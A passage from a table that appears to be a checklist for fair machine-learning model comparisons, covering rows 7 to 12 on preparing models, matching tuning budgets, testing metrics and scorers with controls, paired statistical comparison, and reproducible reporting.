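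| 7. Prepare each model | A network barely learns, or scores far below its official version | Check its scaling, sequence order, masks and code | Give it the inputs it needs |
| 8. Tune | One model had many more attempts | Compare attempts, search methods and computing time | Tune both within the training data, on similar budgets |
| 9. Check the metric | Random or constant predictions score well | Score negative and positive controls | Replace the metric before scoring the models |
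| 10. Check the scorer | The score jumps at one setting | Shuffle the test labels and see whether predictions change | Separate prediction from scoring |
| 11. Compare | The lead is no larger than its variation between splits | Use shared splits and a corrected paired test | Report a tie, or collect more independent data |
| 12. Report | A reader can't tell which step came first | Ask a colleague to rerun the study from the report | Publish the code, the log and a completed info sheet |
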